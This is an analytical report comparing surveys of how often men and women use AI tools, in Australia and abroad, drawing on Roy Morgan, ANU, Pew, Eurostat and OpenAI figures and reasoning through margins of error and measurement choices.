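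If people used AI at work in proportion to their jobs' exposure to it, the office assistant Copilot would have more female users than male. It doesn't, so either exposure is a poor guide to who uses these tools, or something else outweighs it. For instance, employers may give paid Copilot accounts to managers and technical staff first. Employed American men are somewhat more likely than employed American women to use chatbots for work, but that doesn't explain why they would choose Copilot. Testing these explanations would require a breakdown of each platform's users by both occupation and sex, which Roy Morgan has not published.

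### Why is Canva different?

Magic Studio is part of Canva, a design service that many people used before it had AI features, so its gender split may simply be Canva's. If 60% of Canva's Australian customers are women, and male and female customers are equally likely to try the AI tools, then 60% of Magic Studio's users will be women. This is the simplest explanation and probably the best, but without figures for Canva's customers by sex, it is still a conjecture.

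The gender gap among Canva users is more likely to come from something about Canva or the people it attracts than from women being much keener than men on AI images. Pew Research Center found that 24% of American men and 23% of American women use chatbots to create or edit images or videos. If women were much keener, a gap should appear there too.

Teachers, marketing staff and designers all use Canva, and most Australian teachers are women, but teachers alone would have to make up a large share of Magic Studio's users to explain its skew toward women. If three quarters of the people in a set of occupations are women, and Magic Studio's remaining users are split like the population, those occupations would have to supply about 38% of its users, or 520,000 people. Teaching, marketing, administration and small businesses might together supply that many. *How People Use ChatGPT* found that education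 and content creation were among the subjects more common in women's conversations, which slightly supports this explanation, although the study covered a different product in four other countries.

Differences in leisure could also help explain the gap. The Australian Government reports that 39% of women and 25% of men take part in cultural activities such as visual arts, music, dance and craft. Women are therefore about 1.6 times as likely as men to do these activities, and about 1.5 times as likely to use Canva's Magic Studio. The similarity may be a coincidence, since people who dance or sing often don't need design software, and many Canva users are making slides for work.

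### Early users and heavy users

About 80% of ChatGPT's early users were men, according to estimates made after its launch and reported by Gülen (2025) in *There are more women using ChatGPT than men now*. By June 2025, OpenAI's data showed slightly more users with typically female names than typically male ones. In Britain, Ipsos (2025) counted 5.4 million men and 4.1 million women using OpenAI's services in February 2025, so men were 57% of the total. The number of women had grown by 145% over 2024 and the number of men by 98%.

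That 57% is the same as the male share of Gemini users in Australia in early 2026. Perhaps men tend to try each new AI platform first and women follow as it becomes familiar. If so, Claude, with only 777,000 Australian users, would still be at an early stage. Pew Research Center found that 48% of American men and 38% of women had heard a lot about chatbots, and people who follow the subject are more likely to know that alternatives to ChatGPT exist.

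This idea is less persuasive for Gemini and Copilot. Both date from 2023 and already have millions of Australian users, yet the male share of their users is about the same as ChatGPT's was in Britain a year earlier. Magic Studio doesn't fit the idea at all, because it is also fairly new and much smaller than either, but most of its users are women.

The order in which people take up platforms may be a better explanation. Most people start with ChatGPT, which 76% of male AI users and 79% of female AI users in Australia use. Gemini, Copilot and Claude are more often additions to it, and people who use AI a lot have more reason to add one because they reach the limits of a free account or find that one assistant is better at a particular job. Telsyte attributes much of the movement between services to these two causes. It also found that the proportion of people with five or more services is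 nearly twice as high among daily users.

Men seem to be heavier users, at least in the United States, where 27% of men and 20% of women use chatbots every day, making men 1.35 times as likely to be daily users. In Australia, men are 1.37 times as likely as women to use Gemini and 1.4 times as likely to use Copilot. Heavier use would explain why men lead on all three general assistants that compete with ChatGPT but not on ChatGPT itself. This explanation doesn't depend on income, so it can apply to Gemini. Canva's tools are more specialised, so there is less reason to expect heavy chatbot users to adopt them.

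Heavier use by men seems the most promising explanation for the differences that employment doesn't account for, but the evidence is indirect. The daily figures are American, and Telsyte doesn't separate men from women. People might also use AI more often because they have several platforms to choose from, rather than the reverse. Roy Morgan could test the explanation with answers it already has by comparing men and women who use only one platform with those who use two or more. If heavier use is the reason, men should be a minority of the people who use only ChatGPT and a clear majority of those who combine it with Gemini or Copilot.

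## Do other Australian surveys also find that men and women use AI equally?

In the closest independent check, researchers at the Australian National University (ANU) found no link between gender and having used generative AI. Their survey was too small to rule out a lead for men of two or three percentage points, so the result is consistent with both an even split and the small gap calculated earlier from Roy Morgan's figures. Most other Australian surveys don't publish separate usage figures for men and women. Of the two that report a gap, one found higher use among men and the other found higher use among women.

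### The Australian National University survey

Herrington, Biddle and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,577 adults between 8 and 19 October 2025 for *AI Adoption in Australia*, in a project the university ran with Google. They defined generative AI as models that produce text, images and other content in response to a prompt, such as ChatGPT, Dall-E and Claude. They asked about deliberate use, telling people not to count products that happen to have generative AI inside them. They found that 48.6% had deliberately used generative AI.

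Gender had no association with generative AI use, although the researchers don't give separate percentages for men and women. The share of people who had used it fell sharply with age, from more than 70% of those under 35 to 17.2% of those aged 65 to 74 and 12.3% of those aged 75 and over. It was also higher among people with a degree (66.7%) than among those who had not finished school (24.5%), and almost 14 percentage points higher in capital cities than elsewhere.

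The ANU researchers asked whether people had ever used generative AI, so someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 counts as a user. Roy Morgan counts only use in an average four weeks. The ANU sample came from a consumer panel owned by a company called the Online Research Unit, whereas Roy Morgan does most of its interviews face to face or by telephone. The ANU survey also left out people aged 14 to 17, whom Roy Morgan includes.

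These differences make the agreement on gender more convincing. If Roy Morgan's interviewers missed a particular group of women, for example, an online panel would be unlikely to miss the same group.

But a survey can find "no association" even when the rates differ slightly. The sample probably had about 1,790 people of each sex, so the difference between their usage rates has a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points, or 3.6 with the smallest design effect among the online panels discussed earlier. If men were 2.6 points ahead, a survey of this size would have only about a one in three chance of detecting the gap. It would almost certainly have detected a gap of 10 points. The researchers did report a 17-point difference between the same men and women in their interest in emerging technology.

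It is also unclear whether the researchers compared all men with all women, or men and women of similar age and education. They used statistical models to make the second kind of comparison for some other questions. If they did so here, the result would leave out any gap caused by women living longer. Based on the ANU survey's age figures, that effect would put men about one point ahead.

ANU's news release *Almost half of Australian adults have used Generative AI* (2026) came out on 9 July, five days before Roy Morgan's gender figures. But ANU conducted its interviews three to five months earlier than Roy Morgan did, so the two totals are from different points in a growing market.

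### Surveys that don't report use by gender

The Australian Digital Inclusion Index measures how easily people can get online, afford internet access and use what they find there. The 2025 edition, *Measuring Australia's Digital Divide* (Thomas, McCosker and colleagues, 2025), used a 2024 survey of 3,065 people and found that 45.6% had recently used a generative AI tool. The researchers point out that their survey reaches more digitally excluded people than many surveys of AI do. This makes the Index a useful check on online panels.

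The report breaks AI use down by age, education, language, disability and occupation, but not by gender. The Index's online dashboard has a gender view of the same data. Thomas and colleagues do report that 57.1% of men and 50.7% of women worked from home at least weekly. They would probably have mentioned a similar gap in AI use if they had found one, but this is a guess.

auDA's *Digital Lives of Australians 2026* (2026) comes from the body that administers internet addresses ending in .au. Its survey of 2,080 adults ran from 27 February to 5 March, within the same quarter as Roy Morgan's interviews, and found that 61% had used AI for at least one purpose, up from 56% in 2025. The respondents belonged to PureProfile, a market research panel that people choose to join. The sample had 1,027 men and 1,053 women, so auDA must have the figures for each, but it doesn't publish them. It names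 people with disability (39%) and people aged 50 and over (40%) as groups with low use, and doesn't name women.

Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) reports a survey of 2,010 adults that the polling firm Talbot Mills Research conducted in late January. The survey found that 58% used AI tools for work or personal purposes, the same overall figure as Roy Morgan's. The report mentions gender differences in several opinions about AI, but only age differences in AI use. Telsyte's release has no gender figures.

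Researchers usually mention a large gender gap when they find one, so these omissions are weak evidence against a large gap but no evidence against a small one. With about 1,000 people of each sex, the auDA and Safe AI Campaign surveys could each miss a gap of about 4 points.

One study, which covered only Gen Z Australians, found that 90% had used generative AI, "equally across men and women", according to Medianet. Dudley-Nicholson's *Gen Z feels trapped between the pros and cons of gen AI* attributes the study to The Insight Centre and adds that the men were more confident users. The study partly compensates for the lack of an age breakdown in Roy Morgan's gender figures. It suggests that young men and women are equally likely to have used AI, although neither sex could be very far ahead when 90% of the whole group has used it.

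### Surveys that find a gap

The best Australian evidence that men use AI more than women is Fifth Quadrant's *How Generative AI Is Redefining Search*. The market research company surveyed 1,000 people in November 2025 and found that 64% used AI. Among those users, 73% of men and 65% of women used it at least weekly. That 8-point gap is about the size of its margin of error.

One Fifth Quadrant chart covers 311 male AI users and 250 female ones, from a sample that was half men and half women. At face value, that means 62% of men and 50% of women used AI, though Fifth Quadrant doesn't publish those percentages itself.

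However, the chart leaves out 35 of the survey's 596 AI users. If all 35 were women, the women's rate would be 57% and the gap about 5 points, which is within the margin of error for a sample this small. The counts are also unweighted. Among the people Fifth Quadrant interviewed, men probably did use AI at a higher rate than women, but a 12-point gap would very likely have shown up in the ANU survey, which had more than three times as many respondents a month earlier.

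Mediaweek's *Australians embrace generative AI in shopping, but demand transparency* reports the contrary result from a white paper by Bench Media, an advertising agency: 52% of women and 42% of men use AI weekly. Neither that article nor Creative Brands' *The AI trust gap*, which covers the same white paper, gives the sample size or the wording of the question.

A 10-point gap would exceed the margin of error in a simple random sample of about 400 or more, so it is probably not due to chance. It may instead be due to what the survey asked. The white paper is about what shoppers expect from brands, and the surrounding figures are about using AI to research products and decide what to buy. Mediaweek reports that six in ten people aged 18 to 24 use AI at least weekly "for product research". If the gender figures come from the same question, they show that women use AI more for shopping, which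 could be true even if men and women use AI equally overall.

The two results are hard to reconcile otherwise, because the overall share of people using AI every week is similar in both surveys. Fifth Quadrant's figures work out at about 44% of all respondents, and Bench Media's figures for men and women average 47%. Both gaps appear to date from 2025. Apart from Roy Morgan's, the 2026 surveys of the general public don't publish the figures needed to see whether either gap has lasted.

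This table sets the surveys side by side. Roy Morgan's usage rates by gender are the calculated ones from earlier.

| Survey | Interviews | Ages | What counts as use | Sample | Total | Men and women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues | 2024 | 18+ | Recent use of a generative AI tool | 3,065, including more digitally excluded people | 45.6% | Not in the report; gender view on dashboard |
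| Herrington and colleagues | October 2025 | 18+ | Ever used generative AI deliberately | 3,577, online panel | 48.6% | No association; no percentages given |
| Fifth Quadrant | November 2025 | Not stated | Uses at least one AI tool | 1,000 | 64% | Weekly, among users: men 73%, women 65% |
| Mediaweek (Bench Media) | Probably 2025 | Not stated | Weekly use, possibly for shopping | Not stated | Not stated | Men 42%, women 52% |
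| Safe AI Campaign | January 2026 | 18+ | Uses AI tools for work or personal purposes | 2,010, online | 58% | Not published |
| Roy Morgan | January–March 2026 | 14+ | Any AI tool in an average four weeks | 14,646, mixed methods | 58% | Men about 59%, women about 57% |
| auDA | February–March 2026 | 18+ | Has used AI for any purpose | 2,080, opt-in online panel | 61% | Not published |
| Telsyte | April–May 2026 | 16+ | Uses AI, including AI built into devices | 2,023, online | 77% (63% monthly) | Not in the release |

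### Why do the totals run from under half to 77%?

The gap between Telsyte's 77% and Roy Morgan's 58% is easy to explain. Telsyte's figure falls to 63% when only people who use AI at least monthly are counted. Telsyte also did its survey about two and a half months later, and by its own figures the share of the population using AI monthly was growing by about two percentage points a month, which would account for the remaining 5 points. Telsyte's figure may also be higher because it counts features that come with a phone, such as Apple Intelligence.

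The ANU total is harder to explain. It counts people who have ever used AI, while Roy Morgan's counts only those who used it in the past four weeks, so the ANU figure should be higher, but it is 9 points lower. At the growth rate Telsyte reports for all users, the four months between the surveys would be enough to close the gap. Other surveys show much slower growth. The Safe AI Campaign's total rose by one point between August 2025 and January 2026, and it was already 57% two months before the ANU survey began.

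Including teenagers makes little difference. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, found in *Talking to machines* that 78% of children aged 10 to 17 had used an AI assistant, so excluding teenagers lowers a survey's total. But people aged 14 to 17 are only about 6% of the population Roy Morgan surveys, and without them its 58% figure would fall by about half a percentage point.

The wording of the question probably matters more. Two of the surveys in the table asked about generative AI, and both found that just under half of people used it. EY (2026) also found that almost half of Australians said they had used conversational and generative AI. When researchers asked about "AI" or "AI tools", the share was between 58% and 77%. "Generative AI" is a technical term, and some people who chat with an assistant on their phone may not realise it applies to what they do. Bench Media's research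 is an exception, since it found that three in four Australians used generative AI tools to research or compare purchases.

The surveys' figures differ mainly for older people. The ANU survey, the Digital Inclusion Index and Roy Morgan all put use among younger adults at around 70%. For people aged 65 and over, Roy Morgan's figure is 31% and the ANU survey's is about 15%. The Index found 15.5% among people aged 65 to 74 in 2024, and 10.6% among those aged 75 and over. auDA's figure of 40% for everyone aged 50 and over is close to Roy Morgan's figures for the same ages.

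Audience measurement suggests that the lower survey figures for older people miss some of their AI use. *AI use surges as Australians embrace artificial intelligence tools* (Lee, 2025) reports that the measurement service Ipsos iris counted 12.7 million Australians aged 14 and over visiting an AI website or app in April 2025. That was 57% of the population, compared with 40% of people aged 65 and over. Six months later, only about 15% of that older group told the ANU researchers that they had ever used generative AI deliberately. Some of the visits may have been accidental or very brief, but many older people may also have forgotten them or not thought of them as using generative AI.

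Education could also contribute, because Herrington and colleagues weighted their results by education and Roy Morgan may not. Based on the ANU figures, a sample whose share of graduates was 10 percentage points too high would overstate AI use by two or three points. Education can't be the main reason, because auDA also weighted by it and still found 61%.

### Could the definition change the gender result?

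The disagreement about older people has little effect on the comparison between men and women. Because women live longer, the ANU survey's age pattern puts men's overall rate of AI use about one percentage point above women's, compared with three quarters of a point for Roy Morgan's.

A broader definition of AI use will usually narrow the gap between men and women. Suppose Roy Morgan had also counted AI built into phones and search results, and that this reclassified a third of the remaining non-users of each sex as users. The total would rise to about 72%, and men's lead would shrink from 2.6 points to 1.7, because a larger share of women were non-users.

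That example assumes that men and women notice built-in AI equally well. The ANU researchers found that 54.8% of Australians said they were aware when they were interacting with it. Awareness was much higher among people who had used generative AI (72.8%) than among those who hadn't (37.8%), and it also varied with age and education. Herrington and colleagues don't mention a gender difference in awareness, so there is no particular reason to think a broader definition would favour either sex.

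Requiring more frequent use could have a larger effect. If 64% of men and 64% of women use AI, and Fifth Quadrant's weekly figures are right, then about 47% of all men and 42% of all women use it every week. The gender gap would therefore be 5 points for weekly use but zero for any use at all. The American figures on daily use in the previous section fit this pattern. Roy Morgan counts people who used AI at least once in four weeks, a threshold between these two, which may be why its figures imply a small lead for men when the ANU survey found none.

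Bench Media's result is the only Australian one that contradicts this, and it may be about shopping. The ANU survey could provide a better test, because Herrington and colleagues asked users how often they used generative AI at home, at work and for study. They found that 48.2% used it less than once a week at home, but they published the answers only for men and women combined.

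## Have women caught up with men in other countries?

American women have almost caught up with men. In February 2026, 50% of men and 47% of women in the United States used AI chatbots, about the same gap as that calculated from Roy Morgan's figures. In the European Union, men were 5 percentage points ahead in 2025. A widely reported review of 18 studies found that women were about 20% less likely than men to use generative AI. Its data date from 2024 or earlier, when American surveys also found much larger gaps, which may explain why it differs from Roy Morgan's even split. Australia appears to be part of a general narrowing, though in most countries with figures, men still use AI more often or for longer.

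### The review that found a 20% gap

*Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Generative AI* (Otis, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) combined other researchers' surveys and found that women used generative AI less than men in nearly all regions, sectors and occupations. The 18 studies covered 143,008 people, according to a passage from the paper quoted in *Gender Divide on AI Adoption* (Roberto, 2025).

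Otis and colleagues had posted an earlier version on 14 October 2024, with 16 studies that together covered 100,000 people in 26 countries. According to the essay *Are women missing out on AI?*, they searched Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, and included every study that recorded both AI use and gender. In that version, women were 24.6% less likely than men to use AI. The one notable exception was a study of American technology workers by the consulting firm BCG, in which women's use was 3% higher than men's, mainly because of senior women in technical jobs.

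The researchers included every study they found, so they could not pick only those with a large gap. But the combined samples were not a cross-section of the public. They included American professionals, Danish workers, early-career scientists and Kenyan entrepreneurs, so the average depends partly on which groups other people had happened to study.

The researchers also used estimates of web traffic from the company Similarweb, covering November 2022 to May 2024. Women made up 42% of ChatGPT's users worldwide, 42.4% of users of the AI search engine Perplexity, 39.6% of users of the image generator Midjourney and 31.2% of visitors to Anthropic, the maker of Claude. If equal numbers of men and women could have visited, women were about 28% less likely than men to use ChatGPT, which agrees fairly well with the surveys.

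### Does access explain the gap?

In two experiments in Kenya, women were less likely than men to use AI even when both were given the same opportunity. Otis and colleagues ran the experiments to test whether women use AI less because fewer of them have been offered it. In one, 640 small-business owners could ask an AI adviser for help through WhatsApp, and women were 14% less likely to do so. In the other, the researchers offered ChatGPT to 17,541 Facebook users, and women were 12% less likely to use it.

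Both gaps are about half the 24.6% average, but the experiments can't show that access explains the other half. The average comes from many countries and occupations. To measure the effect of access, the Kenyan results would have to be compared with the gap among similar Kenyans who had received no offer.

The WhatsApp result is also less certain than the Facebook one. If half of the 640 owners were women, and half of the men asked for advice, a 14% difference would be 7 percentage points, which is within the margin of error of almost 8 points for two groups of that size. The Facebook experiment was large enough to make chance a much less likely explanation.

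The experiments are still good evidence that offering AI equally to women and men does not lead to equal use, but the paper does not establish why. Solène Delecourt, one of the researchers, told Charter, a publication about work, that she could only speculate about the causes.

### The 2026 update

Three of the four researchers have since produced a much larger review, *Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Generative AI Over Time*. Ethier (2026) reports in *Harvard Research* that it combines 76 sources from more than 100 countries. Among about 319,000 people in the studies that gave figures for both sexes, 47.8% of men and 39.3% of women used generative AI.

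Ethier calls this a relative gap of 22%, meaning the men's rate is 22% higher than the women's. Equivalently, women were 18% less likely than men to use it. The 18% is the figure comparable to the earlier review's 20%, and the two are close.

However, the average combines old and new studies. According to Ethier, the gap narrowed over that period but has stayed at around 16% since early 2025. If that figure is also the percentage by which the men's rate exceeds the women's, women are now about 14% less likely than men to use generative AI.

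This is the strongest evidence against the idea that women are catching up everywhere. One weakness is that the 2025 studies may cover different countries and groups from the 2023 studies. The pooled gap can then stay the same even if the gap is shrinking in every country, for instance because the later studies come from places where women started further behind. Surveying the same population with the same question at two different times avoids this problem.

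### Women's share of ChatGPT users

In September 2025, OpenAI's economists and the Harvard economist David Deming published *How People Use ChatGPT*, which found that the gender gap among the chatbot's users had "narrowed dramatically". (The 2026 study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan mentioned earlier has the same name but is separate.) According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, the study covered 1.5 million conversations, and ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users at the time.

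OpenAI did not ask users whether they were men or women. The researchers estimated it from first names:

1. They took a large sample of people who had used ChatGPT in a given week.
2. They looked up each first name in lists of strongly masculine and strongly feminine names. *What do people actually use ChatGPT for?* identifies the sources of these lists as American Social Security data and the World Gender Name Registry.
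3. They left out names that could belong to either sex, as *More personal, less professional* explains.
4. They calculated what percentage of the remaining users had feminine names.

The share with feminine names rose from about 20% in the first few months after ChatGPT's launch to 52.4% by the end of the period.

Axios' *The ChatGPT gender gap is closing* (2025) cautions that names can show broad trends but are not an accurate way to measure use by gender. The effect on the results depends on the kind of error. If the lists assign 5% of names to the wrong sex, the result moves slightly towards an even split. A true female share of 17% would appear as 20%, and one of 52.7% as 52.4%. Errors of this kind would understate the change, so they can't have created it.

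Leaving out ambiguous names is a more serious problem. If 30% of users had names the researchers couldn't classify, and 60% of those users were men, women would make up about 49% of all users instead of 52.4%. The small female majority is therefore uncertain, but no plausible group of unclassified users could account for the rise of more than 30 points from 20%.

The study also covered only free and paid ChatGPT plans for individuals, not accounts that employers provide. Men hold most full-time jobs in countries such as Australia, so they may be a larger share of all ChatGPT users than of the users in the study.

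The figure is also worldwide. ChatGPT grew faster in lower-income countries, and in many of those countries fewer women than men are online, which would tend to hold down the female share. The female share probably rose despite this, but OpenAI's total can't show by how much in any one country.

Independent figures show a similar trend. Similarweb's estimate of 42% for the period up to May 2024 and the 43% that Ipsos measured in Britain in February 2025 both fall between OpenAI's early and late figures. Surveys by Roy Morgan and Pew Research Center found equal use of ChatGPT by women and men in early 2026.

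### What each group asked ChatGPT to do

According to the study's findings, quoted in the blog post *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* (2025), users with feminine names were more likely to send messages about writing (including editing and translation) and practical guidance (such as tutoring and how-to advice). Users with masculine names were more likely to ask for technical help (including programming and data analysis), look for information, or create or change images.

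The result for images is surprising, since most users of Canva's Magic Studio in Australia are women. It supports the earlier suggestion that Magic Studio's female majority comes from Canva's existing customers rather than from women being more interested in AI images. The result for information agrees with Pew Research Center's finding that American men are more likely than women to search with chatbots.

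As women's share of users rose, requests for technical help, which were more common among men, fell from 18% of work-related messages in July 2024 to just over 10% a year later. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025. Women may have joined because ChatGPT had become useful for more everyday tasks, or the mix of tasks may have changed because more women joined. Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, told Axios that the key to a more even balance was growth beyond the first enthusiasts, which fits either explanation.

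### Surveys of whole populations

The clearest evidence of women catching up comes from the United States. Pew Research Center found that 39% of men and 28% of women had used a chatbot in 2024, a gap of 11 points. By February 2026, the figures were 50% and 47%, a gap of 3 points.

Pew changed its question between the two surveys. In 2024, it asked people who had heard at least a little about chatbots whether they had "ever used" one. In 2026, it asked whether people ever use them. Someone who had tried ChatGPT once and given up might say yes to the first question and no to the second. If more men than women had done that, the new wording would make the gap look smaller. But to account for the whole change, the share who had tried chatbots and stopped would have to be 8 points higher among men than among women, which seems unlikely.

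The remaining 3-point gap is close to the margin of error, which is at least 2.7 points. Pew describes the two rates as similar.

Other American surveys from 2024 also found large gaps. *Gen AI gender gap* (2024), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, found that 50% of men and 37% of women had used generative AI in the previous 12 months. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) cites another survey, of Americans aged 18 to 64, that found a gap of 8.45 points. By late 2025, an international study by Bick and colleagues was finding much smaller differences, according to *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), which suggests that women may simply have started later.

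A recent American survey of more than 5,000 adults is less encouraging. *Are Women Being Left Out of AI?* (2026), from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, found that women were more likely than men to have never used AI. However, records of people's desktop browsing showed no statistically significant difference in whether men and women had ever used it.

This fits the possibility, raised earlier, that women forget or overlook more of their AI use than men do, which could explain Roy Morgan's small gap. But the browsing records don't establish this, because they leave out phones and a real difference may not be statistically significant. They do show that men who use AI spend 4.6% of their browsing time on it, compared with 2.9% for women.

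The best figures for Europe come from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Its *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) reports that 35% of men and 30% of women aged 16 to 74 had used generative AI in the previous three months. National statistical offices did most of the interviews in the second quarter of 2025, about nine months before Roy Morgan's. They surveyed around 330,000 people, according to Our World in Data (2026), so chance can't explain the 5-point gap.

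Eurostat asked people whether they had used tools such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Midjourney "to create content like text, images, programming code, or videos". Someone who only asks a chatbot for facts might answer no. This may be one reason the EU total is only 33%, although use also varies by country, from 18% in Romania to 48% in Denmark. Euronews (2026) counted 21 EU countries where men used AI more than women, so the gap is not limited to a few large countries. Eurostat first asked about AI in 2025, so it has no earlier figure for comparison.

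Two national studies suggest that the gap is still substantial in parts of Europe. A 2026 German study, summarised in the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Digital gender gap in AI persists*, found a usage gap of 8% after accounting for age, education, income, work, skills and attitudes. The gap was particularly clear for people who used AI at least once a month, which is close to Roy Morgan's measure. In Italy, *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025) found that women were 5 percentage points less likely than men to use generative AI at ages 18 to 34, and 17 points at 65 and over.

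The British evidence is mixed. Ofcom, the communications regulator, describes a "rapid adoption of AI tools" in *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026), and Neowin's *Men are ditching TV for YouTube* gives Ofcom's overall figure as 54% of adults. The comparison between men and women comes from earlier data, in which *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* found that men's lead in frequent personal use grew slightly, from 4.6 percentage points in 2023 to 5.7 in 2024.

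This table compares the surveys that have a rate for each sex. The last two columns are calculated from those rates.

| Source | When | What counts as use | Men | Women | Gap in points | Women less likely by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gen AI gender gap*, US | Published July 2024 | Generative AI in the past 12 months | 50% | 37% | 13 | 26% |
| Pew Research Center, US | 2024 | Has ever used a chatbot | 39% | 28% | 11 | 28% |
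| Eurostat, EU | 2025 | Generative AI in the past three months | 35% | 30% | 5 | 14% |
| Pew Research Center, US | February 2026 | Ever uses chatbots | 50% | 47% | 3 | 6% |
| Pew Research Center, US | February 2026 | Uses chatbots daily | 27% | 20% | 7 | 26% |
| Review of 76 sources (Ethier) | Various | Varies by study | 47.8% | 39.3% | 8.5 | 18% |
| Roy Morgan, Australia | January–March 2026 | Any AI tool in an average four weeks | 59.3% | 56.7% | 2.6 | 4% |

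### Why do the results differ so much?

When the surveys were done probably matters most. The 18-study review came out in 2024, so its newest surveys are at least a year older than Roy Morgan's. In the United States, where Pew surveyed the whole adult population both times, women went from being 28% less likely than men to use chatbots to being 6% less likely. That change is larger than the gap in the review.

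The gap also looks larger or smaller depending on how researchers express it. Eurostat's gap of 5 percentage points, between 30% of women and 35% of men, means European women are about 14% less likely than men to use generative AI, which is closer to the review's 20%. The same gap in points is a larger relative difference when fewer people use something.

The gap in percentage points can grow while the relative gap shrinks. If men's use of a product rises from 10% to 30% and women's from 5% to 24%, the gap grows from 5 points to 6, but women go from half as likely as men to use it to 80% as likely. Something like this may have happened in Britain, where men's lead grew by about one point while AI use was spreading.

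Some studies use a third measure, odds, which are the number of people who do something divided by the number who don't. According to eWeek's *Women 20% Less Likely to Use Generative AI Than Men, Study Finds*, the 18-study review pooled 12 of its studies and found that women's odds of using generative AI were 22% lower than men's. The gap in likelihood is smaller. If half of men use AI, their odds are 1 and women's are 0.78, which means about 44% of women use it. Women are then about 12% less likely than men to use AI.

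On this measure, the review and Eurostat agree almost exactly, because 35% and 30% work out at 20% lower odds for women. The contradiction with Australia also shrinks. With overall use at 58%, as Roy Morgan found, these are the gaps that each version of the review's result would produce:

- women 20% less likely than men: 65% of men and 52% of women, a gap of 13 points
- women's odds 22% lower than men's: 61% of men and 55% of women, a gap of 6 points

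Roy Morgan's figures imply a gap of 2.6 points, or about 5 at most under the widest margin of error considered earlier. The Australian gap is therefore smaller than the review's on either measure, but much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing percentages of different things.

Results for ChatGPT are also a poor guide to AI use as a whole, because a gender gap can grow on other tools even when equal numbers of men and women use ChatGPT. In Pew's 2026 survey, 44% of both men and women used ChatGPT, so the 3-point gap in overall use comes from the people who use only other chatbots, about 6% of men and 3% of women. OpenAI's study could not detect a gap of this kind. Ethier reports, based on web traffic, that women spend less time than men on the ten most visited AI tools and that the difference is growing for the most advanced products.

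The size of the gap may also depend on who is studied, particularly where an institution sets the rules. *Are women missing out on AI?* describes an experiment at a Norwegian business school in which 87% of male students and 83% of female students said they would use AI if their course allowed it. If the course banned it, 67% of men and 46% of women said they still would, so the ban widened the gap from 4 points to 21. Studies of students or employees can therefore find gaps that partly reflect differences in how men and women respond to rules, and these gaps would be smaller in a survey that also covers use at home.

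Age probably doesn't explain why the review found a larger gap than Roy Morgan did. The review's studies of workers and early-career scientists would include few retired people. In Italy, the gap was largest among older people, so including few of them should have made the review's gap smaller.

### Is Australia unusual?

Australia closely resembles the United States in the platforms that men and women use and in the overall gap between them of about 3 points. An even split in Australia would have been surprising in 2024, but by 2026 it was roughly what was to be expected from the American figures.

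Australia's gender gap in AI use is small compared with the EU's. The difference between the two gaps is slightly larger than it looks, because Eurostat, unlike Roy Morgan, leaves out people over 74. This excludes many older women, who use AI least.

One explanation is that Europe is at an earlier stage of adoption. Overall use was 33% in the EU in 2025 and 58% in Australia in early 2026, and the 76-source review argues that the gap shrinks as people become familiar with AI. The American figures are consistent with this: the gap fell from 11 points to 3 as overall use rose from 33% to 49%. Italy also fits the pattern, with a large gap and one of the lowest rates of use in the EU.

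But the level of use can't be the whole explanation. The United States in 2024 and the EU in 2025 had the same overall rate, 33%, but the American gap was more than twice as large. According to the 76-source review, familiarity is also unlikely to be enough, because obstacles in workplaces and other institutions will probably keep the gap from closing on its own. If women in every country were 14% less likely than men to use AI, as the latest pooled figure implies, Australia's gap would be almost 9 points. Its actual gap is much smaller, so the stall in the average does not apply everywhere.

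There is less sign that women are catching up in how often they use AI. American women are now 26% less likely than men to use chatbots every day, about the same relative gap as the American surveys found for any use in 2024. Daily use may follow the same course a few years later, or men may remain the heavier users. Pew did not ask a comparable question in its earlier surveys, so the 2026 figures don't show which is more likely.

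## Do men and women use AI equally at work?

Men probably use AI at work more than women do. Surveys comparing the two in the United States, Britain and Denmark found this gap, and in Denmark it exists even between people in the same occupation. The gap narrowed in Britain and Denmark between 2023 and 2024, and it is smaller in Danish workplaces that encourage AI use or train people in it. The clearest Australian figures, 61% of men and 40% of women, date from February 2024. Roy Morgan's results suggest that the gap is no longer that large, but more recent figures for Australian workers by gender are hard to find.

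### Equal numbers of users, unequal amounts of use

Roy Morgan's four-week measure counts occasional and constant users alike, so it can miss differences in how often men and women use AI. In the US, Pew Research Center found that 50% of men and 47% of women use chatbots, but 27% of men and 20% of women use them daily.

Take 100 men and 100 women, and suppose that daily users open a chatbot on all 28 days of a four-week period, while other users do so on three. The total days of use are then:

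- men: 27 × 28 + 23 × 3 = 825
- women: 20 × 28 + 27 × 3 = 641

There are 6% more male users than female users, but the men have 29% more days of use. The difference would be larger if men also used AI for longer each day.

In Britain, men's lead in frequent use of generative AI for work shrank between 2023 and 2024. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* reports that the share of men who frequently used it for work rose from 11.5% to 15.2%, while the share of women rose from 8.0% to 13.0%. Women were 30% less likely than men to be frequent users at work in 2023 and 14% less likely in 2024. Men's lead in personal use, however, grew over the same year.

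Lean In, an organisation that promotes women's advancement, published more recent American figures in *Women use AI less often at work and get less credit*. Its March 2026 survey of 1,015 adults found that 33% of men and 27% of women used AI at work daily or constantly, and that 78% of men and 73% of women had ever used it there. Lean In gives a margin of error of 3.1 points for the whole sample. If about 600 respondents had jobs, the margin on a difference between men and women would be roughly 7 points, so chance could explain the 6-point gap in daily use. Still, Pew Research Center found a similar gap in daily use with a sample five times as large.

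### Australian office workers

The software company Salesforce commissioned the 2024 Australian survey from the polling firm YouGov. Salesforce's *Australians Embracing Generative AI at Work, but Trust Gap Remains* reports that 61% of men and 40% of women were using or trying generative AI. Duthie's *Adoption of Generative AI Surges in Australia, But Women Remain Wary* (2024) gives the sample as 1,011 full-time office workers.

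Overall, 53% used AI at work, which implies that about 62% of the sample were men, or roughly 625 men and 385 women. With a sample that size, the 21-point gap between men and women is too large to be due to chance, since its margin of error is about 6 points.

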